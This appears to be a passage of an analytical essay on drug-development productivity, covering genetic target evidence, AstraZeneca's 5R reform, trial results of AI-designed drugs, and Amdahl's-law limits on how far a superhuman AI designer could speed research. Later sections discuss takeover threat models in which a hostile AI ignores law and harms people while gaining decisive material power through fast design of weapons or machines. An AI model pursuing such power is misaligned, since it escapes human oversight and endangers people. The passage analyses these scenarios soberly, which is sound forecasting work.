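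Researchers found most of this genetic evidence after the drug projects began, so companies had not simply favored the projects with genetic support. But a successful drug may attract research into its target and disease, which would make the evidence look more predictive than it was at the time. King and colleagues tested for this and found that older evidence did predict later approvals for single-gene diseases. *ct-validation* (2026), which describes an open tool for such studies, notes that the 2.6 figure is hard to reproduce because it depends on commercial data. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* (2026) got a similar figure, 2.76, with newer genetic data.

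Genetics has probably had little effect on industry totals so far. In Minikel and colleagues' data, 4.8% of combinations in active trials had genetic support, compared with 4.2% of those that companies had stopped developing. If combinations with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed, that difference would raise the average success rate by only about 1%, far too little to explain the rise in approvals after 2010. If every project had genetic support and the advantage stayed the same, the average would rise about 2.4-fold, which would offset roughly 12 years of Eroom's law.

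That is optimistic, because a genetic link is only a starting point. For type 2 diabetes, marketed drugs target four of the 19 genes behind single-gene forms of the disease, but only three of the 862 genes with weaker links from large population studies. Progress from a genetic discovery has also been slow, taking an average of 13 years to reach a first trial based on it and 21 years to reach approval.

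### AstraZeneca's reform

AstraZeneca tried to improve its choice of candidates across a whole research unit. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (Cook et al., 2014) reviewed the company's small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010 and set out the "5R framework", a checklist for judging whether a project has the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. Of the Phase II projects with some genetic link between target and disease, 73% were still active or had succeeded, compared with 43% of the others.

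AstraZeneca began to change its research strategy in 2011. *Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* (Morgan et al., 2018) describes the results. The share of drug candidates that completed Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016, according to BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018). Menelas Pangalos, who ran the unit, led the research from inside the company.

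The lung cancer drug osimertinib shows what the company was aiming for. It blocks a mutant protein that makes tumours resistant to earlier drugs, and doctors can test for the mutation before treatment. Scans showed within weeks whether the drug was shrinking tumours, which it did substantially in about 60% of patients. The FDA approved it in November 2015, less than three years after the first patient took it.

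The fourfold rise probably overstates the effect of the checklist. AstraZeneca started well below the industry average, so some recovery was likely anyway. A drug typically takes about eight years from the start of Phase I to the end of Phase III, so many of the drugs that finished by 2016 must have started before the reform. The company may also have dropped its weakest projects in 2011, which would raise later pass rates without improving the remaining drugs.

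A higher success rate does not necessarily mean more drugs. A company that cuts its candidates from 50 to 10 while raising its success rate from 4% to 19% still gets about two drugs, though it spends much less on failures. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) also pointed out that AstraZeneca's figures covered well-established targets and conventional types of drug. A harder test would be whether the same checklist improves the success rate for targets that nobody has tried in patients.

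## Clinical results of drugs designed with AI

AI drug companies promise better drug candidates for the same money, much like AstraZeneca's checklist, and they face the same doubt, because it is much easier to succeed with a target that other drugs have already shown to work than with a new one. No drug discovered or designed with AI had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, though one may win it early in 2027.

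Baricitinib, an arthritis pill, is the nearest thing to an exception. In February 2020, scientists at the British company BenevolentAI suggested it for Covid-19 after using software to search medical papers and databases. In the RECOVERY trial, 12% of hospital patients who received it died within 28 days, compared with 14% of the others, and the FDA approved this use in 2022. But other companies had already made the drug and tested its safety, so AI contributed only the new use.

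### What AI does at each step

Software helps researchers choose a target by ranking proteins on combined evidence, such as gene activity in diseased tissue, human genetics and published papers. Other programs, of which DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best known, predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. This helps chemists when nobody has worked out the shape by experiment, but the predicted shape does not show whether the protein matters in the disease.

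Virtual screening replaces the robots of high-throughput screening with a calculation. A docking program fits a digital model of each compound into a pocket in the protein, tries many positions and scores the best fit. The compounds do not have to exist yet. Suppliers' catalogues list tens of billions of compounds, most of which can be made to order. In 2019 Jiankun Lyu and colleagues docked 138 million compounds against a dopamine receptor and had 549 of them made and tested, one of which worked at an extremely low concentration.

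Docking ten billion compounds at one second each would take a single processor 317 years. Researchers can instead dock a sample, train a machine-learning model on the results to predict the other compounds' scores, and dock only those with the best predictions. If 1% of the compounds remain, a thousand processors can dock them in little more than a day.

In the model of search described earlier, going from a million candidates to ten billion raises the expected top score from 4.86 to about 6.45 standard deviations. If predictive validity is 0.4, the expected true value of the top-scoring candidate rises from 1.95 to 2.58. A company could get the same gain from its original million candidates by raising predictive validity to 0.53. Even this comparison overstates the benefit of virtual screening, because a docking score only estimates the result of a binding assay, which itself only loosely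 predicts results in patients.

Generative models propose new molecules instead of searching a list. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes how Insilico Medicine, seeking a drug against the enzyme TNIK, used software to generate molecules that could form a hydrogen bond with a specific part of the enzyme and fill a deep pocket beside it. Other models estimate whether a compound will dissolve, resist breakdown by the liver or disturb the heart's rhythm. These models are trained on compounds that chemists have already tested, so they are most reliable for similar compounds.

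Scannell expects AI to help mainly with chemistry, which he thinks is rarely what limits drug research. AI also needs training data that resembles the real problem. For diseases such as Alzheimer's, much of the data comes from the same laboratory models that have failed to identify good drugs.

### Success rates by phase

The most cited count comes from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024), which covers companies built around AI. These companies had put 75 compounds into trials since 2015, and 67 were still in trials in 2023, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* (Lopes, Coletti and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of the compounds with results, 21 of 24 had passed Phase I and four of ten had passed Phase II.

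The Phase I result is probably not luck. If the true pass rate were 60%, the figure Sertkaya and colleagues took from published studies, 21 or more of 24 compounds would pass only about once in 300 tries. The Phase II result of four successes in ten could easily be luck, since it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the data firm PitchBook compared this 40% with an industry average of 29%. Even at a true rate of 29%, ten compounds would produce four or more successes about a third of the time. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* (2026) gives a newer Phase II figure of 45%, also from limited data.

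AI may be improving the molecules but not the choice of targets. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* argues that Phase I mostly tests how a molecule behaves in the body, while Phase II tests whether the target matters to the disease. PitchBook suggested that better targets might explain the high Phase I success rate, but better targets should help most in Phase II.

The Phase I results may not be due entirely to AI either. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Andreas Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. A fair comparison would match each drug designed with AI to an ordinary drug whose target is equally familiar.

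The results also depend on which drugs count as AI drugs. Jayatunga and colleagues included compounds for which AI had chosen the target, designed the molecule or found a new use for an existing drug. Existing drugs have usually already passed safety tests, so including them raises the Phase I success rate without showing that AI can design safe molecules. Because the researchers focused on AI companies, they also left out drugs that large companies designed with similar software.

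Even if drugs designed with AI do pass Phase I more often, the saving per approval would be modest. Raising the Phase I pass rate from 60% to 87.5% would produce 46% more approvals per candidate entering trials, but each approval would still need as many candidates in Phases II and III. Based on Sertkaya and colleagues' cost figures, the change would save about $62 million of the $516 million cash cost per approval, or 12%, which would offset less than two years of Eroom's law. Companies made a similar gain in the 1990s, when better tests of how the body absorbs and breaks down drugs removed many failures, but overall success rates did not rise.

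IQVIA found a similar pattern. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares AI-enabled programmes at small companies with other programmes at companies of the same type and size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes passed Phase I, a substantially higher rate than the other group's. The two groups had similar Phase II rates, and there were too few Phase III results to analyse.

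IQVIA's researchers counted only programmes where they had verified that AI was involved, which is better than relying on companies' claims. But the largest group of these programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target, so Bender's objection applies too. Roland calls the group small without giving its size or the comparison group's pass rate. If there were 20 programmes, for example, a 75% pass rate would be compatible with a true rate from about 51% to 91%.

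Roland makes a reasonable case that the gain is real. If AI had only helped companies get weak drugs through Phase I, more of them should have failed in Phase II, and they did not. However, IQVIA found no effect of AI on the overall speed or efficiency of development. Success rates across the industry were also unchanged from the year before.

### How many results would settle the question

Suppose that 10% of ordinary drugs entering Phase II get through Phase III, and that AI doubles this to 20%. (Citeline's pass rates imply about 15% for the whole industry.) If the ordinary rate is already known, the number of AI programmes needed is

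n = (1.96 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the ordinary rate and p₁ the improved one. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. With these rates,

n = (1.96 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 86

Eighty-six AI programmes would have to enter Phase II and either fail or finish Phase III. If about 55% of drugs in Phase III passed, as in Citeline's figures, this would give 86 Phase II results and around 31 Phase III results. Jayatunga and colleagues had ten Phase II results.

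A known ordinary rate is a generous assumption, because rates differ so much between diseases. Comparing AI programmes with a matched group of ordinary ones takes more:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ 0.1² = 196

That is nearly 400 programmes, and more if several share a target and so tend to succeed or fail together. Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, accepts that AI drugs have not yet shown a higher success rate in trials and attributes this to the small number that have finished late-stage development, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). He has good reason to claim otherwise, so his admission carries some weight.

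### Rentosertib and a new target

Insilico's rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the most advanced test of whether AI can find a new drug target. The disease scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico's software identified TNIK as the target, a protein that helps activate the cells that form scar tissue. According to AIAIAI.FYI, one of the lead investigators says that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

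*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate for final animal tests. This usually takes three to four years, according to Singh (2026) in *AI in drug discovery*, so Insilico saved roughly two years. After a Phase I trial in 78 healthy people, 71 patients in China took one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, alongside their usual medicines.

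This Phase IIa trial was mainly meant to check safety, but the investigators also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 mL on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo.

With about 18 people in each group, these averages are very uncertain. Xu and colleagues, who published the trial in 2025, gave 95% ranges of 11 to 186 mL for the highest dose and −116 to 76 mL for placebo. The 95% range for the difference of 119 mL is therefore about −10 to 250 mL. The investigators also tested three doses, and the best of three small groups tends to look better than it is.

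Other drugs for the same disease have looked about as good at this stage. After 36 weeks, lung capacity had risen by 23 mL in patients taking buloxibutid and fallen by 114 mL in the controls, according to *ERS Congress 2025*. Bexotegrast also slowed the loss of lung capacity in a 12-week trial, but its maker abandoned the next trial in 2025 over safety concerns.

Insilico began Phase III in September 2026. The trial will treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals and clinics for 52 weeks, and should run until the end of 2029. Human testing began in late 2021, so it will have taken about eight years by then, four times the time saved in the laboratory. Cutting a year from the laboratory stage lowers a drug's capitalised cost by only about 3.5%, based on DiMasi and colleagues' 1991 figures.

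### Zasocitinib and a known target

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is much closer to approval. Nimbus Therapeutics used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds and find one that blocks TYK2, an enzyme involved in inflammation. Takeda bought the drug for $4 billion and ran two Phase III trials with 693 and 1,108 patients.

Takeda (2026) reported that about 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo and 30–32% on apremilast, an older pill. Serious adverse events affected 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib, 1.5% on apremilast and under 1% on placebo, though Takeda said it had found no new safety problems. The FDA should decide on the drug in the first quarter of 2027.

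Researchers knew that blocking TYK2 helps treat plaque psoriasis before Nimbus identified its compound in 2020. Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu has the same target, as Pharmaceutical Technology's *Takeda to seek approval of plaque psoriasis pill* notes, and had worked well in a Phase II trial published in 2018.

A better molecule can still make a large difference when the target is right. In a head-to-head trial, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients, over 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. This is the best evidence so far that computer-aided design can improve a drug's efficacy as well as its safety in Phase I. But such a molecule did not require Nimbus's software. Alumis reported that about 65% of patients on its TYK2 drug had improved by at least 90% after 24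 weeks, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). On zasocitinib, 52–61% had improved that much by week 16, and the rate was still rising.

Zasocitinib is the only drug to succeed in Phase III that might count as designed by AI. Its design relied on physics simulations, which chemists had used for decades before the current enthusiasm for AI, and Nimbus's own head of research told PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

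Better design did not make the trials noticeably shorter or smaller. If the FDA approves zasocitinib on time, about seven years will have passed since Nimbus identified it. Sertkaya and colleagues found that an average drug takes roughly that long from the start of Phase I. Zasocitinib's effect is so large that about 20 patients would be enough to show that it beats placebo. Takeda collected data on nearly 3,000 because it also needed to compare the drug with apremilast and gather evidence on long-term safety.

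Generate Biomedicines is also using AI to improve on a known approach. Its asthma antibody, GB-0895, blocks TSLP, a signalling protein that an approved antibody already targets, but patients would need it only every six months. Two Phase III trials, each planned to enrol 786 people, should have results in late 2028 or early 2029.

### Programmes that failed or stopped

Most of the well-known failures involved targets or mechanisms that nobody had shown to work in the disease.

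| Drug and company | Disease | What AI contributed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| REC-994, Recursion | Clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain | A new use for an existing compound | Phase II with 62 patients; early signs of benefit did not last |
| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | Eczema | The target and help with the molecule | Phase IIa with about 90 patients; no better than placebo |
| VRG50635, Verge Genomics | Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) | The target | Failed in an early trial |
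| EXS-21546, Exscientia | Cancer | The molecule | Stopped during early trials |
| DSP-1181, Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | The molecule | Stopped after Phase I |

Recursion found REC-994 by a modern form of phenotypic screening, in which its scientists switched off a disease gene in human cells, photographed the cells, and used software to look for compounds that made them look healthy again. In the trial, patients took one of two doses or a placebo for a year. The drug was safe, and scans showed signs that the higher dose was shrinking the clusters of abnormal blood vessels in patients' brains. Longer follow-up did not confirm this, so the appearance of the cells was evidently a poor predictor of the drug's effect in patients. Recursion dropped the drug in 2025.

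*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) includes Verge's drug among several "high-profile setbacks". ALS destroys the nerve cells that control movement, and most conventional drugs for it have failed too. The setbacks therefore show that AI has not made choosing targets reliable, but not that it is worse at this than human scientists.

Some programmes ended before anyone had properly tested whether the drug worked. Exscientia stopped its cancer drug after a competitor's data suggested that this kind of drug had limited benefit, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. Another of its drugs, DSP-1181, had a good safety record in Phase I, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. Exscientia had said that the early research took less than a year, compared with a typical four and a half, but the programme ended, so the time saved brought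 no benefit.

No drugs designed with newer AI systems have results in patients yet. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of DeepMind, originally expected its first trials in 2025 and later moved the date to the end of 2026. A drug designed with a general-purpose model released in 2026 would not enter trials before 2027, even at Insilico's pace of 12 to 18 months from the start of a project to a preclinical candidate.

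### Forecasting trials

AI could be more valuable as a decision tool if it could predict which drugs will fail in patients. Investment in AI drug discovery more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, to $8.4 billion, but it goes mainly to areas such as molecule design, according to a McKinsey report cited in KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. A few firms now simulate whole trials instead. BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, uses DNA data to build virtual patients who match a trial's entry criteria, then models how they would respond to the drug.

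In July 2026 the company gave Reuters its forecasts for several important trials before the results were known. Five of the first six were right, including the failure of del-desiran, a muscle-disease drug that Novartis had expected to bring in $5 billion a year. The other wrongly predicted success for pelacarsen, another Novartis drug, which did not reduce heart attacks and strokes.

Forecasts shared in advance are much more credible than explanations given afterwards. But coin tosses would get at least five out of six right about 11% of the time, and experienced analysts should do better than that. The biophysicist Michael Levitt, who shared a Nobel Prize for computer models of molecules, said at a 2026 meeting in Shanghai that "we don't have good computer models for patients". If BioinvestGPT stayed as accurate over dozens of trials and clearly beat the analysts' forecasts, companies could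 avoid some Phase III failures, which cost far more than virtual screening can save.

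## What the record implies for parallel search by a more capable designer

The drugs developed with AI and tested so far came from teams that used software for one or two steps and did the rest in the usual way. A system far more capable than any human scientist could plan and run thousands of entire research programmes at once, including directing the laboratory work. It might make drugs cheaper to develop, which earlier improvements in tools failed to do, or it might run into the same obstacles sooner.

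The answer also matters outside medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, defined "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, can control laboratory equipment, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He later used the same definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* for the level of AI that makes him worry about civilisation. Some arguments about that danger assume that such a system would soon gain decisive material power by designing weapons or machines that nobody else could match. Other people would have time to notice and respond if turning a design into a working object takes years however clever the designer is, but they might not if it takes weeks.

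### What a perfect designer could save

A drug takes 12 to 15 years to go from first research to approval, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026), and the median drug spends 8.3 of those years in clinical development. Suppose a twelve-year programme consists of five years in the laboratory and seven years of human trials and review, which is slightly more generous to the designer. Eliminating all the laboratory time would cut the programme to seven years, making it only about 1.7 times as fast (12 ÷ 7).

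Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the time that the designer can speed up, and s is how many times faster that part runs.

| What changes | Years to approval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 1 |
| Laboratory work runs ten times faster | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Laboratory work takes no time | 7 | 1.7 |
| Laboratory work takes no time, and the human stage is 20% shorter | 5.6 | 2.1 |
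| Laboratory work takes no time, and the human stage is half as long | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Laboratory work takes no time, and the human stage takes one year | 1 | 12 |

Once laboratory work runs ten times faster, further speedups can save at most another six months. The 20% cut comes from an estimate that OpenAI cites for AI tools that find patients, improve trial designs and spot failing treatments early. For the whole programme to run ten times as fast, the human stage would have to shrink from seven years to about 1.2 years. People who disagree about how much AI could speed up medicine mostly disagree about whether the human stage can shrink that much.

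Structural biology, where AI has done best, may already show the effect of this rule. According to OpenAI, AlphaFold cut the time it takes to get a protein's structure from months to minutes. But in a 2025 study that OpenAI also cites, researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a rate only 45–49% higher than that of comparable colleagues. The measure is imperfect, because a good prediction can make an experiment unnecessary, but it suggests that other steps soon became the slow ones.

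### More results per year, or the first result sooner

A designer that runs many programmes at once can get far more results per year without getting the first one much sooner. Suppose one company starts ten programmes a year and another starts a thousand, and each programme takes seven years of human testing and has a one-in-eight chance of approval. Neither company gets a drug approved in the first seven years. After that, the first company gets about 1.25 drugs a year and the second about 125.

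Running programmes in parallel removes the delay that failures cause. If a company ran one seven-year programme at a time at the same odds, it would wait 56 years on average for a success, or less in practice because most failures end early. If it ran twenty independent programmes at once, it would have a 93% chance of at least one success after seven years. Running 20,000 would hardly shorten the wait further, though it could produce a better drug.

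The number of volunteers is another limit. At the average trial sizes and pass rates in Sertkaya and colleagues' data, a thousand programmes a year would need about 330,000 volunteers annually, even with only one trial in each phase. That may be feasible for common diseases, but rare diseases do not have enough patients.

Running more tests at once can also reduce the number of rounds a search needs, though not in proportion. Suppose a scientist has to find the right setting among a million, arranged in order, and each test shows whether a setting is too low or too high. Nine tests at once divide the range into ten parts, so the search takes six rounds. With 999 tests at once, it takes two. About a hundred times as many tests per round makes the search three times as fast. Real experiments give noisier results and have no such neat order, so they would probably need more rounds.

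The length of each round then matters a great deal. By Sertkaya and colleagues' average timings, Phase II results arrive about five years after Phase I starts. A designer that needed three rounds of such results would wait about fifteen years, however many drugs it tested in each round. If it could learn the same thing from human cells in a week, three rounds would take less than a month.

### The case for delay

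David Shaywitz, a physician who has worked in drug research and investment, emphasizes this difference in feedback in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). AI systems improve fast when they can check their answers quickly, cheaply and accurately. They can test a program by running it, but a drug's final result may come from a trial that takes years. He writes that no amount of computing can make a neurodegenerative disease progress faster so that researchers learn sooner whether a drug worked.

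Shaywitz draws on an essay by Daphne Koller, the founder of the AI drug company insitro. Koller divides the work into finding what drives a disease, designing a drug against it, and showing that the drug helps patients. AI has advanced furthest in the second step. In *Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands*, according to insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype*, she calls the resulting drugs "better keys" for the "wrong locks". About a quarter of the drug–target pairs in the 2024 pipeline involved only 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs. Some of this crowding may reflect financial caution rather than ignorance of biology, and Koller has a commercial interest in the argument because insitro works on the first step. But her description fits the trial results so far, in which drugs designed with AI passed Phase I unusually often and Phase II at about the ordinary rate.

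Computational work in drug design has concentrated on the properties that are easy to measure. Deep Phenotype, insitro's newsletter, notes that laboratory tests of how the body absorbs and breaks down a compound give rapid feedback. But researchers rarely measure how much of a drug reaches the right human tissue, and they learn this late and at great expense.

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a paper by Andreas Bender with Shaywitz, Scannell and others, compares equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates at each stage of development. It finds that better success in trials, especially around Phase II, has the greatest effect. Bender and Isidro Cortés-Ciriano similarly argued in 2021 that the quality of decisions about which compounds to take forward matters more than speed or cost. The 2026 paper also notes that chemists know of more than a million compounds that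 act on some biological target, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. A system that designed another million such compounds would add little unless it could also predict which ones would help patients.

Scannell told Lubroth that computer methods in biology often lack good data rather than good algorithms, and that new data can be slow to produce. Giving AI data from poor models, he said, "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He also asks why AI should raise overall productivity when DNA sequencing, X-ray crystallography, genetically altered animals and laboratory-made human proteins did not. The comparison is a reasonable starting point for a forecast, since each of those advances also looked transformative. It is weaker for the kind of system Amodei has in mind, because the earlier advances were tools for human scientists, who still had to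 decide what to measure and what to try next.

Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon* argues that even a very intelligent system could not replace the missing data with simulation, because nobody can simulate how a disease progresses until someone has fully recorded its progress in a living body. Biologists have no rules for a patient comparable to the equations that describe the atmosphere. But a full record may not be necessary. Chemists improved beta blockers without anything like a complete account of the heart, because they had a test that responded in the right way. Koller likewise thinks drug developers don't need a universal model of human biology if they have good models of the parts that matter.

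Scannell's broadest argument is that drug development is a "sociotechnical" problem, a term he takes from the innovation scholar Fred Steward. The Apollo programme was a technoscientific problem, which engineers could solve with enough money. The spread of refrigeration through the food supply was sociotechnical because economics, regulation and working practices all had to change together, and Scannell expects the same to be true of AI in drug research.

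Scannell borrows an example from Shaywitz. A single large steam engine once drove all the machines in an American factory through belts and shafts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the belts, so productivity barely changed. The large gains came over the next 20 or 30 years, as owners rebuilt their factories around small motors at each workstation. Scannell suspects that many companies that call themselves AI-native have likewise added AI to an old way of working, and that nobody yet knows what the new way should look like.

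Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use the same history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting those products adopted. They argue that adoption is limited by how fast people and institutions change, and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. That describes hospitals and regulators well. But the factory owners were slow partly because they already had buildings, machines and habits to replace, so the argument applies less to a system that could plan a new laboratory from scratch, though that system would still need hospitals to run its trials.

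If promising drug candidates became cheap, places in trials would become scarce, and Scannell expects whoever controlled the remaining bottlenecks to take much of the profit. He also predicts that companies would crowd into the same areas, as they have with cancer drugs. Total output could then rise by much less than in a model of one efficient company.

The physician Emilia Javorsky argues that technology companies have repeatedly entered medicine without understanding what limits its progress. Marcus agrees in *F cancer* and calls Amodei's hope of doubling the human lifespan within a decade deluded. Past failures by outsiders are a good reason to doubt confident forecasts, but they do not show which steps a more capable system could not speed up.

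### The case for speed

Nearly all of these objections concern a designer that makes more candidates and judges them with existing tests. Amodei imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs robots or people to carry them out, and invents new methods of measurement. He thinks people who call AI a tool for analysing data have misunderstood this proposal.

Amodei argues that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. His examples include gene editing with CRISPR, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. His evidence is that the same people often make several of them, and that many could have come earlier. Scientists knew about the bacterial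 system behind CRISPR in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene editor.

The ten-year wait for a cell model of hepatitis C supports part of this argument, since a cleverer scientist might have found one sooner. But genome sequencing is also on Amodei's list, and it became far cheaper during the same decades that approvals per dollar fell. Developing such tools ten times as fast would not necessarily produce useful drugs ten times as fast.

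A better designer could also learn more from each experiment. The supplement to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* describes a method that looked for chemical features that distinguish bitter compounds. It picked out pieces of sugar rings, mainly because many natural products are bitter and also carry sugars. Adding thousands of similar compounds to the data would have reinforced the mistake. A scientist who suspected the problem could test a few bitter compounds without sugars and a few non-bitter ones with sugars. Greater intelligence should help most with choosing such experiments, because the choice depends on reasoning rather than throughput.

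Combining tests with different faults is another way to raise predictive validity. Scannell told Lubroth that drug companies rarely build this kind of evidence on purpose. The varied animal studies behind his own company's compounds came from a neuroscientist, Laura Dugan, who ran them over 25 years. Most of those studies did not depend on each other's results, so a system with enough laboratories could have run them in parallel and finished the whole set in about the time the slowest one took. In this case, parallel work would have produced a better test as well as more candidates.

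However, a new test must be validated before anyone relies on it. Early in his career Shaywitz worked on biomarkers at Merck, where teams wanted a great deal of validation before they would stop a project because of one. Persuading a regulator to accept a biomarker as the main result of a trial is harder still, and usually requires measuring both the early signal and the later outcome in many patients. AI could shorten this work where old trials kept blood samples or scans, because the patients' outcomes are already known. If a new kind of measurement can't be made on stored material, researchers would have to measure new patients and wait for their outcomes.

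Amodei's argument about human trials matters most to the calculation above. He thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. He expects drugs with large effects to take about a year from start to finish, and thinks "a few tries" at each problem would be enough.

The fast cases in HIV and leukaemia support the link between large effects and short trials, but they also show its limits. A large effect reduces the number of patients a trial needs, but it doesn't shorten the time a disease takes to respond or a rare side effect takes to appear. Amodei also argues that regulators could have approved the Covid-19 vaccines in about two months instead of nine. But the main Pfizer–BioNTech trial took about three and a half months to record 170 infections, so approval in two months would have meant accepting evidence from antibodies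 alone or deliberately infecting volunteers.

OpenAI's report includes a more recent fast case, from 2025, in which a group from several institutions developed a personalised CRISPR therapy for one infant in six months. They knew which gene to correct and had a single patient to treat, so they didn't need to search for a target or run a large trial. This is good evidence that development can be very fast when people know the cause of a disease and have a tool that acts on it directly, but most common diseases have no single fault to correct.

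In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue more generally that AI could speed up research. They expect AI research effort to grow far faster than the human scientific workforce and think it could bring a century of technological progress within a decade. They accept that physical experiments would slow some fields. Their argument depends on other fields advancing quickly anyway, and on many more machines and experiments making up for some of the delay.

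### The bottlenecks that optimists accept

Amodei allows for more delay than his headline forecast suggests. He lists five limits on an intelligent system: the speed of the outside world, missing data, problems too complex to predict, constraints from people, and physical laws. He accepts that experiments take a certain amount of time and must be repeated, so he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. He also notes that even if scientists doubled the human lifespan within the decade, they might not know it yet, because people would still have to live that long.

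He and Scannell agree more than their tone suggests. Both think better laboratory models would shorten the work, and both expect human trials to take time. They differ mainly on how quickly a capable system could produce such models and find drugs with large effects. Nobody has measured either speed, and the historical record covers only human scientists.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei's forecast is too cautious because it seems to assume a million systems slightly smarter than the best humans and gives no reason why progress should stop there. Amodei does say in a footnote that AI will probably help build better AI, but he expects the effect on other sciences to be limited because greater intelligence brings diminishing gains once other things are the bottleneck.

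Greater intelligence would help most if today's scientists waste much of the information they already have, which they may. Drug companies repeated many failed approaches, and careful readers could have seen before the large trials that the evidence for NXY-059 was weak. But even a perfect reasoner could not tell which of two theories is true if both fit all existing data equally well. It would have to design an experiment to distinguish them and wait for the result.

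### Where drugs are a poor guide

Several causes of Eroom's law would not affect every project. A drug company has to satisfy regulators, persuade insurers to pay and compete with cheap older drugs, but somebody who wanted a new material for private use would not. As Amodei notes, an AI that shared human values would respect the law and avoid harming people, but one that did not might ignore both constraints. Much of the early human testing that Scannell and Singh describe is no longer ethical, which slows drug development but not work on machines or materials.

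A medicine must also help most of the varied people who take it and seriously harm very few of them, whereas a machine may need to work in only one setting. And causing damage is usually easier than curing a disease. Drug approval times are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a hostile actor could become dangerous.

Many engineering fields also have far more accurate simulations than medicine. Engineers can calculate the airflow over a wing or the load on a bridge from well-tested equations, then check the result on a physical model. A very large search works well when the test is that accurate, as in the model of search described earlier, so these fields do not share the weakness of high-throughput screening. Design may also take up more of the total time. If 90% of a project consists of design and calculation, and that part runs a hundred times faster, the whole project runs about nine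 times faster by Amdahl's law.

Engineers can sometimes find out sooner whether a part will last for years by running it hotter or under heavier loads and extrapolating from how it fails. Such a test resembles a surrogate endpoint and can mislead in the same way, but engineers often understand the physics well enough for it to be useful. Doctors have no comparable way to speed up a slow disease.

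Good equations do not remove every limit. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless, and Amodei expects even a very powerful AI to see only slightly further ahead than people do. His other example is particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but need a larger accelerator to choose between them. An AI might help build the accelerator sooner, but people or existing machines would still have to build it from real materials.

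Chipmakers, unlike drug developers, have good simulations and no equivalent of the FDA, yet the number of researchers needed to sustain Moore's law has still grown 18-fold since the early 1970s. A system running as millions of copies could match that increase immediately. Whether chips would then improve faster depends on how much of the work is held up by factories and test runs.

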